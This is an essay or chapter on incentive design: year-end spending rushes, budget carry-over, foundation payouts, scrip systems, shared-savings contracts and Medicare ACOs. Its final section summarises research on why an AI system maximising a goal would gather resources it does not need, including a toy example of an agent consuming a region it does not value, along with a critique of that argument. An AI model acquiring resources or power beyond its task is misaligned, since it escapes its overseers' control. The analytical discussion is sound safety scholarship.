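Liebman and Mahoney fitted a model to the September rush and used it to estimate the welfare gain from carry-over. In the January 2018 revision of their paper, the gain is about 13% on one assumption about how quickly returns fall as an agency spends more, and about 20.5% on another that fits the data about as well. The often-cited gain of "up to 13%" comes from the abstract of their 2013 working paper, and the abstract of the 2017 article leaves it out. A 13% gain means that Congress could let an agency carry money over, cut its budget by 13%, and get the same value from it, though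 no agency has tried this.

### Higher prices and doubtful ratings

Year-end spending rushes are common elsewhere. *December Fever in Public Finance* (Eichenauer, 2020) studied daily payments by 27 rich countries to the World Bank and found that the end of the financial year itself caused spikes in payments. The spikes were smaller in countries with better administration. Unexpected demand for money reduced year-end spending, as the reserve explanation predicts, because an agency that has drawn on its reserve has less left to spend before the year ends.

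Uncertainty about income can have the same effect as uncertainty about demand. The EBRD's *Do governments go Christmas shopping* reports that Estonia's government tends to delay spending on investment and the military until it knows its total revenue, while its spending on health care and schools stays steady.

An agency can also waste money at the year's end by paying too much for things it needs. Klymak and Baumann (2022), in *Paying over the odds at the end of the fiscal year*, examined 10.79 million Ukrainian government purchases from 2017 to 2021. A typical purchase attracted 2.2 bidders in January but only 1.4 in December, the last month of the financial year. Relative to the price the buyer expected, bids were at least 1% higher in December than in an average month. Klymak and Baumann also estimated suppliers' costs from their bids and concluded that profit margins on less competitive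 contracts were about 7.5% higher at the year's end. This estimate is less certain than the 1% figure because it depends on a model of how firms bid.

A later US study, Fichtner and Albanese's *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste* (2018), found no drop in quality at year-end among 208 federal IT projects from 2014 to 2017. On a scale from 1 to 5, information officers gave projects that began in the last month of the year an average rating of 4.11, compared with 3.90 for the rest.

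Fichtner and Albanese's study is the weaker of the two because it covered fewer projects, compared months instead of weeks, and didn't allow for differences between agencies. But comparing months can't fully explain why the results differ, because Liebman and Mahoney also found lower scores for the last month as a whole. Fichtner and Albanese also warn that the ratings may be unreliable, citing a government audit that found understated risk ratings for 19 out of 25 programmes. This weakens both studies, perhaps the earlier one more, since its whole result comes from such ratings. The size of the drop in quality therefore seems uncertain, although the rush to spend seems well established.

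### Procrastination in Britain

British departments' year-end rush to spend did not fade when they could keep unspent money, so the risk of losing it doesn't fully explain the rush. Baumann (2019), in *Putting It Off for Later*, argues that departments procrastinate. Their performance depends on what they achieve over the whole financial year, so they can put off the effort of spending until March, when the year ends.

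*Putting it off for later* compares March spending with the monthly average for every year from 1990–91 to 2013–14. Britain first had no carry-over, then full carry-over, then carry-over with tighter limits, and the March spikes didn't seem to change. They were still there in March 2024, when capital spending was £17.3 billion against a monthly average of £8.6 billion (ICAEW, *Chart of the week*), although departments can carry over some of their capital budgets.

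Baumann's remedy is a tax on budget spending, with a rate that changes during the year. For example, a department might have to give up £1.10 of its budget for every pound it spends in March, but only £1 in June. In his model, such taxes smooth spending and make it more efficient. Carry-over could worsen procrastination, because it removes the only deadline that makes the department act.

The British experience doesn't refute the reserve explanation, though, because departments may not have trusted the promise that they could keep their savings. Such distrust would have been justified, since in 2010 the Treasury announced that it would abolish the full carry-over scheme, along with the entitlements departments had built up under it.

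### How much must carry over

Suppose an agency has 100 units of money left in the last week of the year. The best project it can still start returns 0.4 per unit, and the project it would fund next year with a little more money returns 1 per unit. If a share s of unspent money carries over, each unspent unit is worth s to the agency, so it spends now if less than 40% carries over and saves if more does.

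| Share carried over | Value to the agency of saving 100 units | Value of spending them now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | Spend |
| 30% | 30 | 40 | Spend |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | Save |
| 100% | 100 | 40 | Save |

The taxpayer would prefer saving in every row, because money that doesn't carry over returns to the Treasury, where it is worth 1 per unit. When 30% carries over, the agency therefore gives up 100 units of value to get 40. Letting half carry over would prevent this, but not if the year-end project returned 0.6. For this reason, Liebman and Mahoney argue against splitting unspent money between the agency and the Treasury.

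Congress can undo the scheme by cutting the next budget. If it takes back a share t of whatever the agency carries over, the agency keeps s(1 − t). With full carry-over, an agency that loses 70% of its savings this way keeps 30% and goes back to spending in September. Congress has a good reason to make the cut. If it has already chosen the right budget for the agency, it can provide 100 units less when the agency has saved 100. Liebman and Mahoney prove that if Congress can't bind itself, agencies carry over nothing and the reform achieves nothing. If Congress can bind itself, it should set a budget that doesn't depend on what the agency has saved, though this budget can be lower than the old one.

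An agency may also fear that unspent money will make its whole budget look too big. If the agency would lose another 0.2 in value next year by returning a unit this year, it is better off spending the unit on something useless. At a Senate hearing in 2017, Senator Rand Paul repeated stories of military aircraft that hovered at the end of the runway to burn off fuel. These are anecdotes, but an agency with this fear would have a reason to waste fuel this way.

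A promise to let an agency carry over unspent funds can achieve much of the possible gain even if the agency doubts the promise will be kept. Suppose the agency's 100 leftover units could go to projects with returns spread evenly from 0 to 1. Full carry-over would save all 100 and gain 50. If the agency thinks it has only a 25% chance of keeping what it saves, it saves the 25 units with returns below 0.25. Because those units would have gone to the worst projects, saving them gains about 22, or 44% of the maximum. In Liebman and Mahoney's fitted model, a 25% chance achieves more than half the gain.

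Short extensions work for a similar reason. In the same model, letting agencies use old money for one extra month achieves 41% of the gain from full carry-over, two months 66% and four months 90%. During the extension, an agency can spend the old money steadily while keeping the new budget as its reserve, so the rush doesn't just move to the new deadline. Two-year budgets achieve 70% of the gain from full carry-over.

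### When savings pile up

Full carry-over can bring hoarding back. Suppose an agency gets 100 units a year, spends 90 and saves 10 for emergencies that never need more than 30. After ten years it holds 100 units, and at least 70 of them have no likely use, so if it still turns down good projects, it is hoarding. An agency that always expects better projects next year may never spend its savings, like the foundation that keeps waiting for its fund to grow.

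Capping carryover limits how much unspent money an agency can accumulate. Canada lets departments carry over up to 5% of their budgets, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, proposes testing the same cap on American agencies' contract budgets. Each part of an agency would keep its own savings, because an office would have little reason to save if its money went to a less careful one.

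A cap also brings back the spending deadline for any money above it. With a cap of 30, the agency in the example would stop saving after three years and then have 10 units to spend every September. So the cap should be large enough to cover plausible emergencies, and the yearly budget should fall once the agency has filled its reserve. But fear of such a cut discourages agencies from saving, unless Congress fixes its size in advance.

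The Justice Department carried over $1.8 billion between 1994 and 2006. In 2008 Senator Tom Coburn complained that the department ended every year with billions of unspent dollars and didn't return them to taxpayers. The totals alone don't show whether it was saving prudently or hoarding. Complaints like Coburn's give other agencies a reason to empty their accounts.

### Foundations that must pay out

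American law takes the opposite approach with private foundations, which could otherwise keep their money forever. Since 1969 it has required them to pay out a minimum each year, now about 5% of the value of their investments. A foundation that falls short pays a tax of 30% on the shortfall, and a much higher one if it still doesn't distribute the money.

The rule prevents the worst outcome of endless waiting, a fund that grows forever and gives nothing, but it still allows a fund to grow. A foundation with $100 million that earns 7% and pays out $5 million ends the year with $102 million. At that rate, its wealth would be about 2.7 times as large after 50 years.

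It also avoids some of the faults of an expiring budget. A foundation has until the end of the following year to meet its minimum, so it has time to find good projects. It can also count any payment above the minimum towards later years, which removes much of the penalty for spending early.

Foundations do respond to the rule, though perhaps not as intended. In *The Foundation Payout Puzzle* (2001), Akash Deep and Peter Frumkin found that large foundations had long paid out close to 5%, even though their investments earned more. Many seem to treat the minimum as a target. We can't tell from their payout rates whether the grants were any good, or whether the last million dollars each year went to something worse than the first.

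The rule also counts money that leaves the foundation, whether or not it reaches people who need it. Reasonable administrative costs count towards the minimum. Gifts to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts from which donors recommend grants, generally count too. Federal law sets no minimum payout for those accounts, so a foundation can meet its minimum while the money stays invested elsewhere.

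### Water rights

In much of the western United States, a farmer keeps the right to river water only by putting it to beneficial use. Many states end the right, or the unused part of it, after several years of non-use, often five. The rule prevents people from claiming water they don't need and keeping it from others.

But it gives a farmer a reason to use water she doesn't need. Suppose better sprinklers would let her grow the same crop with 60 units of water instead of 100. If the right to the other 40 is worth $20,000 and she thinks she has a 10% chance of losing it, she will spend up to $2,000 on pointless watering to protect it. She may also decide not to buy the sprinklers.

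The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2015 that some Colorado ranchers took more water than their land needed because they feared losing their water rights. According to a 2016 report from the Colorado Water Institute, this fear rests partly on a misunderstanding. When a Colorado court measures a right for a sale or transfer, it looks at how much water the crops consumed, so flooding a field doesn't make the right bigger. If the report is right, some of the waste comes from a mistaken belief about the law and would continue until someone corrected it.

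These accounts show how the rule can cause waste, but not how much water it wastes or how much other users benefit from the rights it frees. Some states have made exceptions that reduce the waste and keep the rule's benefits by letting owners give up water temporarily without losing their rights. Idaho protects rights that their owners place in a state water bank, where other people can rent them. Under a 2013 Colorado law, owners who use less water in an approved conservation programme don't weaken their claim.

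### Money that shrinks

A budget can lose value gradually instead of expiring all at once. Demurrage is a charge for holding money. If unused money shrinks by a share δ each period, the agent acts now when

v > (1 − δ)v′,

where v is the value per unit of using the money now and v′ is the value per unit of using it next period. This is the carry-over rule again, with 1 − δ as the share that carries over. At a rate of 1% a month, 100 units shrink to 89 in a year, so the agent should wait a year only if the later use is worth at least 13% more.

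The gradual loss avoids a rush to spend before a single deadline, and it can stop agents from waiting indefinitely. A charity whose investments grow at 5% a year gains nothing by waiting if it also loses 11% a year to demurrage. But a rate high enough to stop hoarding may also stop prudent saving. In an earlier example, one unit could earn 6 today or an average of 7.6 tomorrow. If the unit lost more than about 21% of its value overnight, the agent would use it today, and the principal would get 1.6 less on average than if the agent had waited with no such loss.

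The German-Argentine merchant Silvio Gesell proposed demurrage for a whole economy in the early twentieth century. He thought people with money could hold out for better terms because money doesn't spoil, while people with goods or labour to sell can't wait. The Austrian town of Wörgl tried the idea in 1932, during the Depression, by issuing its own notes. Holders had to buy a stamp worth 1% of a note's value each month to keep it valid. People spent the notes quickly, and many used them to pay overdue taxes. The town repaired its streets and put people to work. Austria's central bank had the experiment stopped in 1933.

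The Wörgl experiment is a weak test of money that loses value. It lasted just over a year in one small town, and the town spent the notes on public works, which would have created jobs even if the notes had kept their value.

John Maynard Keynes admired Gesell but argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that if banknotes lost value, people would hold other things instead, such as bank deposits, foreign money and jewellery. An agency with a shrinking budget could similarly buy goods to stockpile. Liebman and Mahoney considered whether American agencies already preserve their budgets by "parking" money in contracts they can change later. They doubt that this is common, since agencies buy little fuel or other easily stored goods at the end of the year. Agencies would be more tempted to do it if their budgets lost value every month.

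### The babysitting co-op

In some groups, members earn tokens by doing favours and spend them on favours from others. Members who hoard tokens are usually keen to work but reluctant to ask for anything, so help that others would give goes unused.

Joan and Richard Sweeney described the best-known case in *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (1977). About 150 couples in Washington looked after one another's children and paid in paper slips, each good for half an hour. Couples wanted a reserve of slips in case they needed several evenings out in a row. At one point there weren't enough slips for everyone's reserve, so couples stayed at home and tried to earn more. But a couple could earn only when another went out, so saving became harder as more couples tried to do it.

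Each couple was sensible to save its slips, because they were scarce and a couple that used them to go out might not get another chance to earn more. But together their saving made the group fail, as with the banks that each had good reasons to hold idle cash.

Some members saw this as a problem of behaviour, and the co-op tried a rule that required couples to go out more often. The rule didn't work, but issuing more slips did. Couples who felt they had enough began to go out, which gave others a chance to earn slips, and the co-op did well for a while. Later it issued too many, and plenty of couples wanted to go out but few wanted to babysit.

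Falling prices can also relieve a shortage of ordinary currency, because each unit then buys more. A slip always bought half an hour, so the co-op needed the right number of slips.

### How many tokens to issue

Ian Kash, Eric Friedman and Joseph Halpern worked out how the number of tokens affects such a system in *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2007). In their model, one member at a time needs a favour and must pay one token for it. The system picks a helper at random from the members who are able and willing. Helping takes effort, so each member works only while holding fewer than a certain number of tokens.

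Suppose the group is large and everyone stops working on reaching four tokens. The model then implies the following shares once the tokens have circulated for a long time:

| Average tokens per member | Members with no tokens | Members willing to work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 95% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

When members have one token each on average, nearly half can't pay for a favour when they need one. More tokens help. Fewer members then want to work, but this does no harm in a large group because each favour needs only one worker. At an average of four tokens, however, everyone has as many as they want, so nobody works and the system stops, which Kash, Friedman and Halpern call a monetary crash. In their full model, the crash happens at a lower average because members choose when to stop working, and they stop with fewer tokens when tokens are easy to get.

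In their model, the members' total welfare keeps rising with the number of tokens right up to the crash, so the best number is just below the one that causes it. A designer who isn't sure where the crash will come should issue fewer tokens than the model recommends, since a few refused favours do less harm than a complete stop.

Hoarders, who keep earning tokens long after they have enough, generally make other members worse off. If 100 members share 200 tokens and ten hoarders collect 110 of them, the other 90 have one token each on average, and the share who can't pay rises from 20% to 46%. The designer can offset this by issuing another 90 tokens, provided the hoarders don't collect those too.

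Hoarders also protect the system from a crash, because they keep working when everyone else feels they have enough tokens, so someone is always available to do a favour. Altruists, who help without asking for a token, can make a crash more likely. A few of them make everyone better off, but if there are too many, other members can rely on free help and stop working for tokens, and the altruists may not be able to meet every request themselves.

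These results come from mathematics and simulation, and a real group would have to guess how many hoarders it has. It could guess badly, as the co-op did when its rule about going out treated every couple that stayed at home as a hoarder. Most of those couples were just short of slips.

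## Paying for results and sharing the savings

Besides setting prices and budgets for the resources an agent uses, a principal can pay for what the agent delivers and let the agent decide how.

In the simplest scheme of this kind, the principal names a result, covers the agent's costs if the agent delivers it, and pays nothing otherwise. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, compares Russian and Western work on incentives and calls this rule the cost compensation principle. If x is the agreed result, y is what the agent delivers and c(x) is the agent's cost of delivering x, the payment is

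σ(x, y) = c(x) if y = x, and 0 otherwise.

The principal chooses the x whose value exceeds its cost by the most. Suppose a council wants a contractor to clear blocked drains.

| Miles cleared | Value to the council | Contractor's cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 | 10 | 4 |

The council should order two miles and pay 5 for them. The contractor loses nothing by declining the job, so it would turn down any offer below 5. Paying by the mile would cost the council more, because the second mile costs the contractor 3 and the council would have to offer 3 for every mile, or 6 in total.

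The scheme's weak point is that the contractor nets zero whether it clears the drains or stays at home. The scheme relies on what Novikov calls the benevolence hypothesis, that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. A principal who doubts this can add a bonus, however small, and loses only that amount.

A tiny bonus is enough only if c(x) includes everything the agent minds about the job. Suppose the contractor puts a moral cost of 0.5 on blocking the road to a hospital. The council won't see this cost on any invoice, and if it offers 5.1, the contractor won't clear the drains.

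Incentives are harder to design when one agent's costs depend on what others do. Suppose the job needs two crews, and each crew's costs are 5 if the other turns up and 8 if it doesn't. If the council offers each crew 5 and a small bonus, a crew that expects the other to stay at home will stay at home too. Novikov describes a solution, based on a theorem he proved with Tsvetkov in 2000. The council promises to cover the actual costs of each crew that turns up, whatever the other crew does, and adds the bonus. Turning up is then always each crew's best choice, so both do, and the council never has to pay the 8 it promised. Paying everyone only if the whole job gets done is less reliable, because nobody has a reason to start if they expect the others to stay at home.

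### Reimbursing costs or paying a fixed sum

The council knew what the job should cost. A principal who doesn't know can reimburse whatever the agent spends, or pay a fixed sum and let the agent keep whatever it doesn't spend.

Suppose a job has a budget of 10. It costs 9 if the agent is careless and 6 if it is careful, but being careful takes effort that the agent would pay 1 to avoid. Under reimbursement, a careless agent ends up with 0 and a careful one with −1, so the agent wastes 3 of the principal's money to save itself 1. With a fixed payment of 10, a careless agent ends up with 1 and a careful one with 10 − 6 − 1 = 3.

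But a fixed payment also rewards an agent for doing less. If the payment is 10 and the agent can do a shoddy job for 2 without the principal noticing, the agent keeps 8.

Medicare, America's public health insurance for older and disabled people, reimbursed hospitals' costs until 1983, when it began to pay a fixed price for each type of case. A 1990 study by Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues found that the share of patients who were still unstable when they went home rose from 10% before the change to 15% after it. Other changes in medicine over the same period could explain part of the rise.

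In 1986 the health economists Randall Ellis and Thomas McGuire argued for mixing the two kinds of payment. In their model, a doctor cares about both the patient's benefit and the hospital's profit, but may give the patient too little weight. Let α be the weight on a unit of patient benefit relative to a unit of profit, and let b be the share of its costs that the hospital bears. The doctor provides another day of care when

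α × benefit > b × cost.

A patient should get another day in the hospital when the benefit exceeds the cost. The doctor's choice matches this if the share of costs the hospital bears, b, equals the weight the doctor gives to the patient's benefit, α. If doctors give patients half the proper weight, the hospital should therefore bear half its costs.

For example, suppose the first day in hospital brings a benefit of 10, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. Each day costs 4.8, so the first six days are worth their cost. With α at one half, the hospital provides:

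| Share of costs the hospital bears | Days of care |
|---|---|
| None (full reimbursement) | 10 |
| Half | 6 |
| All (fixed payment) | 1 |

The right mix depends on how much weight doctors give patients, which nobody can observe, so a single rule will be wrong for many hospitals. If a hospital bears half its costs, patients still get one day when its doctors give them only a quarter of the proper weight, but eight days when the doctors give them full weight.

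### When only the agent knows its costs

A low bill may mean that the agent took care or that it had an easy job. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed in 1986 that a principal who sees only the bill should offer a menu of contracts, from which each agent picks the one that suits its own costs.

Suppose some agents have the costs above, 9 without care and 6 with it. For others, the same job costs 12 without care and 9 with it. Taking care has a cost of 1 for both types, and the principal can't tell them apart. In the table, indifferent agents choose the option the principal prefers.

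| Offer | Paid to a low-cost agent | Paid to a high-cost agent | Average if 50% are low-cost | Average if 80% are low-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimburse all costs | 9 | 12 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| Fixed payment of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Choice of a fixed 8, or costs plus a third of any savings below 12 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8.4 |
| Choice of a fixed 7, or all costs | 7 | 12 | 9.5 | 8 |

In the third row, everyone takes care, but the low-cost agent makes a profit of 1. The principal can't avoid this, because a low-cost agent who takes no care has the same bill of 9 as a high-cost agent who takes care. Economists call this kind of profit information rent.

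The offer in the fourth row removes the rent by no longer inducing high-cost agents to take care. This saves 1 on each low-cost agent and wastes 2 on each high-cost one, so it is the better offer when more than two thirds of agents have low costs. The principal then accepts preventable waste by high-cost agents because preventing it would require overpaying the low-cost ones.

Laffont and Tirole's full solution allows for many levels of cost and care. The most efficient agent chooses a fixed price and bears all its own costs, and less efficient agents choose contracts in which the principal bears more of them. (With only two kinds of agent, the third offer would work as well without the fixed 8.)

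A related rule covers how much to buy from each agent. In the textbook form that Novikov gives, the principal treats a unit cost of θ as if it were

θ + F(θ)/f(θ),

where F(θ) is the share of agents with costs of θ or less, and f(θ) is the density of agents at θ. If costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the principal treats a cost of 1 as 1, a cost of 1.5 as 2, and a cost of 2 as 3. It therefore buys the right amount from the cheapest agent and too little from all the others.

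These results assume that the principal can pay as much as it likes. Immorlica, Wu and Lucier (2024), in *Maximal Procurement under a Budget*, study a principal with a fixed budget and no other use for the money, such as a donor who wants a firm to make as much vaccine as possible during a shortage. The best offer is a schedule of payments that rise with output. Any firm above a certain level of efficiency would produce the same amount and receive the whole budget. The most efficient firms could make more, but the donor would have no money left to reward them for it. However large the budget is, some firms are efficient enough to reach this limit.

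If unspent money has some value, the donor should ask more of the most efficient firms and less of the others.

### Sharing the savings

A shared-savings contract falls between reimbursement and a fixed payment. The principal covers the agent's costs and, if they come in below a target, lets the agent keep a share s of the difference. An agency that carries over unspent funds also keeps part of its savings, but only as next year's budget.

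In the job with a budget of 10, a careless agent saves 1 and earns s, while a careful agent saves 4 and earns 4s − 1. Care is therefore worthwhile to the agent when s is above one third.

| Share s | Agent earns without care | Agent earns with care | Agent's choice | Left for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0 | No care | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.6 | Care | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | Care | 2 |
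| 100% | 1 | 3 | Care | 0 |

The agent must also finish the job to earn its share. Without this condition, an agent with a 40% share could do nothing, save the whole 10 and earn 4, far more than the 0.6 it earns with care. The scheme would pay it to hoard. (Some rewards for AI agents guard against this by multiplying success by efficiency, so an efficient failure earns nothing.)

The target matters as much as the share. If the target is 10, the principal pays the agent for a saving of 1 that requires no care. If the target is 9 and the agent's share is just over a third, the agent still takes care, and the principal keeps almost 3.

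Luck can look like savings too. Suppose careless work costs 8 half the time and 12 the other half. An agent that keeps half of any saving below 10, and bears none of the losses, earns 0.5 on average for saving nothing. If it also pays half of any loss, it earns zero on average, but now it faces a risk it may dislike. For a standard model of this trade-off by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, Novikov gives the best share as

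β = 1/(1 + r c″ σ²),

where r is the agent's dislike of risk, c″ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more costly, and σ² is the variance due to luck. If r c″ σ² is 1, the agent should bear half of any gain or loss. If the variance is four times as large, it should bear only a fifth.

The risk of skimping also limits how large the share can be. Suppose again that the agent can do a shoddy job for 2 without the principal noticing, but at a moral cost of 3. Its payoff would be 8s − 3 from the shoddy job and 4s − 1 from the careful one, so it does the careful one only if s is below one half. Shares between a third and a half therefore get careful work, while a larger share leads the agent to do the shoddy job. If the moral cost were 2, no share would get careful work.

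The usual remedy is to measure quality and make payment depend on it. When a task is hard to measure, incentives to save should in theory be weaker, because the agent will otherwise put its effort into whatever the principal can see.

### What Medicare has saved

The largest test of shared savings is in Medicare. Groups of doctors and hospitals called accountable care organisations (ACOs) voluntarily take responsibility for the cost and quality of a set of patients' care. An ACO may share in the savings when it delivers high-quality care and spends money more wisely, according to *Shared Savings Program*, a page by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. *Medicare Accountable Care Organizations* (2024), a report by the Congressional Budget Office, describes the programme as permanent and the largest of its kind in traditional Medicare.

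LaPointe's *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* (November 2026) reported that the programme saved a record $7.4 billion in 2025, of which Medicare kept $2.5 billion. The ACOs earned the other $4.9 billion, about two thirds of the savings, and 80% of them received a payment, according to The Priority Review's *Medicare Shared Savings Program saved more than $2.5 billion in 2025* (2026), a machine-written summary of the official announcement. The split was similar in 2024, with savings of $643 per patient before payments to ACOs and $241 after, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Medicare ACOs saved $2.4B in 2024, setting a new record for the program* (2025).

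These official figures measure how far spending fell below a target, which may differ from what the same patients would have cost without the programme. A more generous target produces larger savings even if doctors change nothing. National Law Review's *What CMS's 2027 Fee Schedule Changes Mean for Shared Savings Program ACOs* (2026) explains that Medicare updates the targets partly by a forecast growth rate. CMS set a minimum for this rate of one percentage point below actual national growth, applied it retroactively to ACOs that started in 2024 or later, and delayed the 2025 results to do so. This minimum can only raise targets, so some of the record 2025 saving may come from the new rule.

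Independent researchers try to estimate what would have happened without ACOs. *Budgetary Impact of the Medicare Shared Savings Program on Traditional Medicare* draws on a 2025 study by Bond and colleagues, which covered 2012 to 2019 and found that ACOs cut spending by 1.2% to 1.9% in their third year and by 3.5% to 4.8% in their sixth. Weaker organisations dropping out could explain part of that improvement, a problem for any study of a voluntary programme. These reductions don't account for the share Medicare pays the ACOs, so Medicare saves money only if those payments are smaller than the reductions.

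The evidence on that question is less encouraging than the official totals. CBO told Congress that the programme was associated with small net savings in its early years. Ryan and Markovitz estimated in 2023 that from 2013 to 2021 it lost money for traditional Medicare but saved money overall, because it reduced what the government paid to private Medicare plans. Ryan (2024) then reported in *Notice of Retraction and Replacement* that the paper hadn't allowed for the way payments to ACOs feed into the rates that the government pays private plans. Correcting this error would reduce the estimated savings on private plans.

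It seems likely that ACOs reduce spending, then, but much less certain how much of the reduction Medicare keeps.

There is some evidence against widespread skimping. CMS's *Performance Year 2024 Financial and Quality Results* (2025) reports that every year since 2019, ACOs have scored higher than comparable groups of doctors on a patient survey about getting timely care. This matters because skimping would often mean longer waits. Every ACO also met the quality reporting requirements in 2025, but that is less reassuring because a test that everyone passes can't identify the worst performers. Neither measure would detect a doctor who left out a scan that the patient didn't know to ask for.

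### Easy targets and easy cases

An agent can earn a share of savings by finding a generous target instead of cutting costs. Medicare at first based each accountable care organisation's spending target on its own past spending. *Accountable Care Organization Efficiency on Entry and Shared Savings Bonuses* explains that this attracted inefficient organisations, which had the most excess spending to cut. Efficient organisations had less to gain, although they were already doing what the programme was meant to encourage.

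In 2017, Medicare began adjusting ACOs' spending targets to reflect average spending in their regions. Suppose an ACO spends $10,000 per patient where the regional average is $10,800. If the adjustment closes half the gap, the ACO's target becomes $10,400. With a 75% share of the savings, it earns $300 per patient without changing anything. That may be a fair reward for past efficiency, and it encourages good organisations to join, but Medicare gets no new savings in return.

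From 2027, CMS will cut the maximum adjustment from 50% to 35% of the gap for low-spending ACOs in the programme's top track, starting with their second agreement. In the example, this would lower the payment for doing nothing new to $210.

The regional adjustment can also hurt an ACO. In interviews for *Factors affecting Accountable Care Organizations' decisions to remain in or exit the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, one ACO said the adjustment had given it a fairer target after years without shared savings. Another ACO's target fell, but it stayed in the programme.

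The programme's tracks work like a menu of contracts. National Law Review reports that ACOs in a track with a 50% share saved more for Medicare than those in the top track, which has a 75% share, but fewer ACOs chose the 50% track. This fits the example above, where a larger share for the agent left less for the principal. But ACOs pick their own track, so the two groups may have differed from the start. CMS is raising the lower share to 60% to make that track more attractive.

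ACOs can also choose whether to bear losses. CMS (2026) reports that 24% of ACOs share only in gains, while 76% also share in losses. Those that share only in gains have limited liability and can profit from lucky years without paying for unlucky ones. In 2025, CMS proposed limiting ACOs to five years in gains-only arrangements.

Even when the target is fair on average, an agent can profit by choosing easy cases. If easy jobs cost 6, hard ones cost 14, and the target is 10 for both, an agent with a 40% share of the savings earns 1.6 from every easy job without trying to reduce costs, and has an incentive to turn hard ones away. Risk adjustment removes this incentive by setting a target of 6 for easy jobs and 14 for hard ones, but it also gives the agent a reason to describe easy jobs as hard.

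With suitable targets, hard cases may offer the largest savings. TechTarget's *REACH ACOs save $2.5B as model prepares for LEAD shift* (2026) covers a smaller Medicare trial called REACH, in which 115 ACOs reported savings of about 6.7% in 2024. According to an industry group, the ACOs in a track for the sickest patients had net savings of 14%. These figures also compare spending with targets, and the group has an interest in the trial's success.

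### The ratchet effect

A principal who sees an agent save money naturally wants to lower the target. An agent that expects this has less reason to save. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

In the earlier job with a budget of 10, suppose the agent keeps half its savings. If the target stays at 10, the agent takes care every year and earns 1 each time. If the principal instead resets the target each year to the previous year's cost, the agent takes care in the first year, reduces the cost to 6 and earns 1. The second year's target is then 6, so taking care would produce no savings to share and leave the agent 1 worse off. It goes back to careless work, and the cost rises to 9. That raises the third year's target to 9, which makes taking care worthwhile again.

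The agent therefore takes care only every other year. By trying to capture all the savings, the principal keeps only 17 of its total budget of 100 over ten years. It would have kept 20 if it had left the target alone.

Medicare resets an ACO's target when the ACO renews its agreement, which happens less often than in the example, but the effect still seems to matter. A commentator quoted by AJMC said that tougher targets after success had caused many organisations to leave the programme. We can't determine from interviews and complaints how much money ACOs chose not to save because they expected a reset.

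One remedy is to add part of the past savings back to the new target. Legal 500's *CMS Finalizes Major Changes Designed To Grow The Medicare Shared Savings Program* (2026) reports that CMS will raise this credit from 50% to 75% for agreements that start in 2027 or later. In a simplified version of the example, an agent with a 50% share and a 50% credit gains from care in the first year and only breaks even in the second. With a 60% share and a 75% credit, the agent gains from care for four years in a row, though the gain is almost zero in the fourth.

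| Year | Target with a 75% credit | Savings with care | Agent earns at a 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 8.25 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 7.69 | 1.69 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 7.27 | 1.27 | −0.24 |

The credit delays the ratchet and costs money. CMS expects all its 2027 changes together to raise payments to ACOs by about $1.1 billion a year.

A stronger remedy is to promise not to reset the target at all. TechTarget describes a new Medicare trial called LEAD, which will replace REACH in January 2027 and promises ACOs ten years without a reset. This gives them time to recover the cost of slow improvements, such as better care for diabetes. But if new drugs or equipment make the job cheap for everyone, a principal with a fixed target keeps paying for savings that require no care. In the example, if careless work came to cost 6, the principal would still owe the agent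 2 every year. Pressure to break the promise would then grow, and ACOs that expect Medicare to break it will hold back their savings from the start.

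## Limiting what an AI system is asked to maximise

Unlike a contractor hired to clear two miles of drain, an AI system told to clear as many drains as possible never finishes, and more money, machines or computing power would nearly always help it clear another. Several proposals therefore limit the goal instead of pricing what the system uses.

### Why an agent gathers more than it needs

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe of separate regions. At each step the agent assigns resources to regions and acts in them, and the resources it holds determine which actions it can take. It picks the plan that maximises the total value it places on the regions' final states.

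In this model a resource never closes off an option, so at worst it is useless. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a cheap lunch if it gives back all the resources it uses and also yields new ones, as solar panels do once they have repaid the energy it took to make them. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources it can spare. They prove three things:

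- At least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from the region, even if it has no use for them.
- If those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
- This is still true if the agent cares about the region, but by less than it gains elsewhere.

Their toy example uses regions made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose region G holds three 0s, and the agent values each 1 there at 1. Region H holds three 1s that the agent doesn't value. If the agent leaves H alone, it can score at most 1, by burning one 0 in G to flip another. If it burns all of H, it can flip all three 0s in G and score 3. Even if it valued each 1 in H at 0.25, leaving H alone would score only 1.75.

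The model makes it easy for the agent to gather resources, because the agent plans perfectly, knows how the world works, isn't part of it, and faces no penalty for holding resources. In the first version of the example, a penalty of more than 1 for each bit burned in H would protect the whole region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the model can't show when an agent with limited reasoning would start to behave this way. It also leaves out agents that care about how they act as well as what results, such as a chess program that considers only legal moves and so won't break into another computer to win.

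Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that such results don't establish the conclusion people draw from them. Even if resources help agents with many different goals, it doesn't follow that those agents would pursue resources, let alone pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

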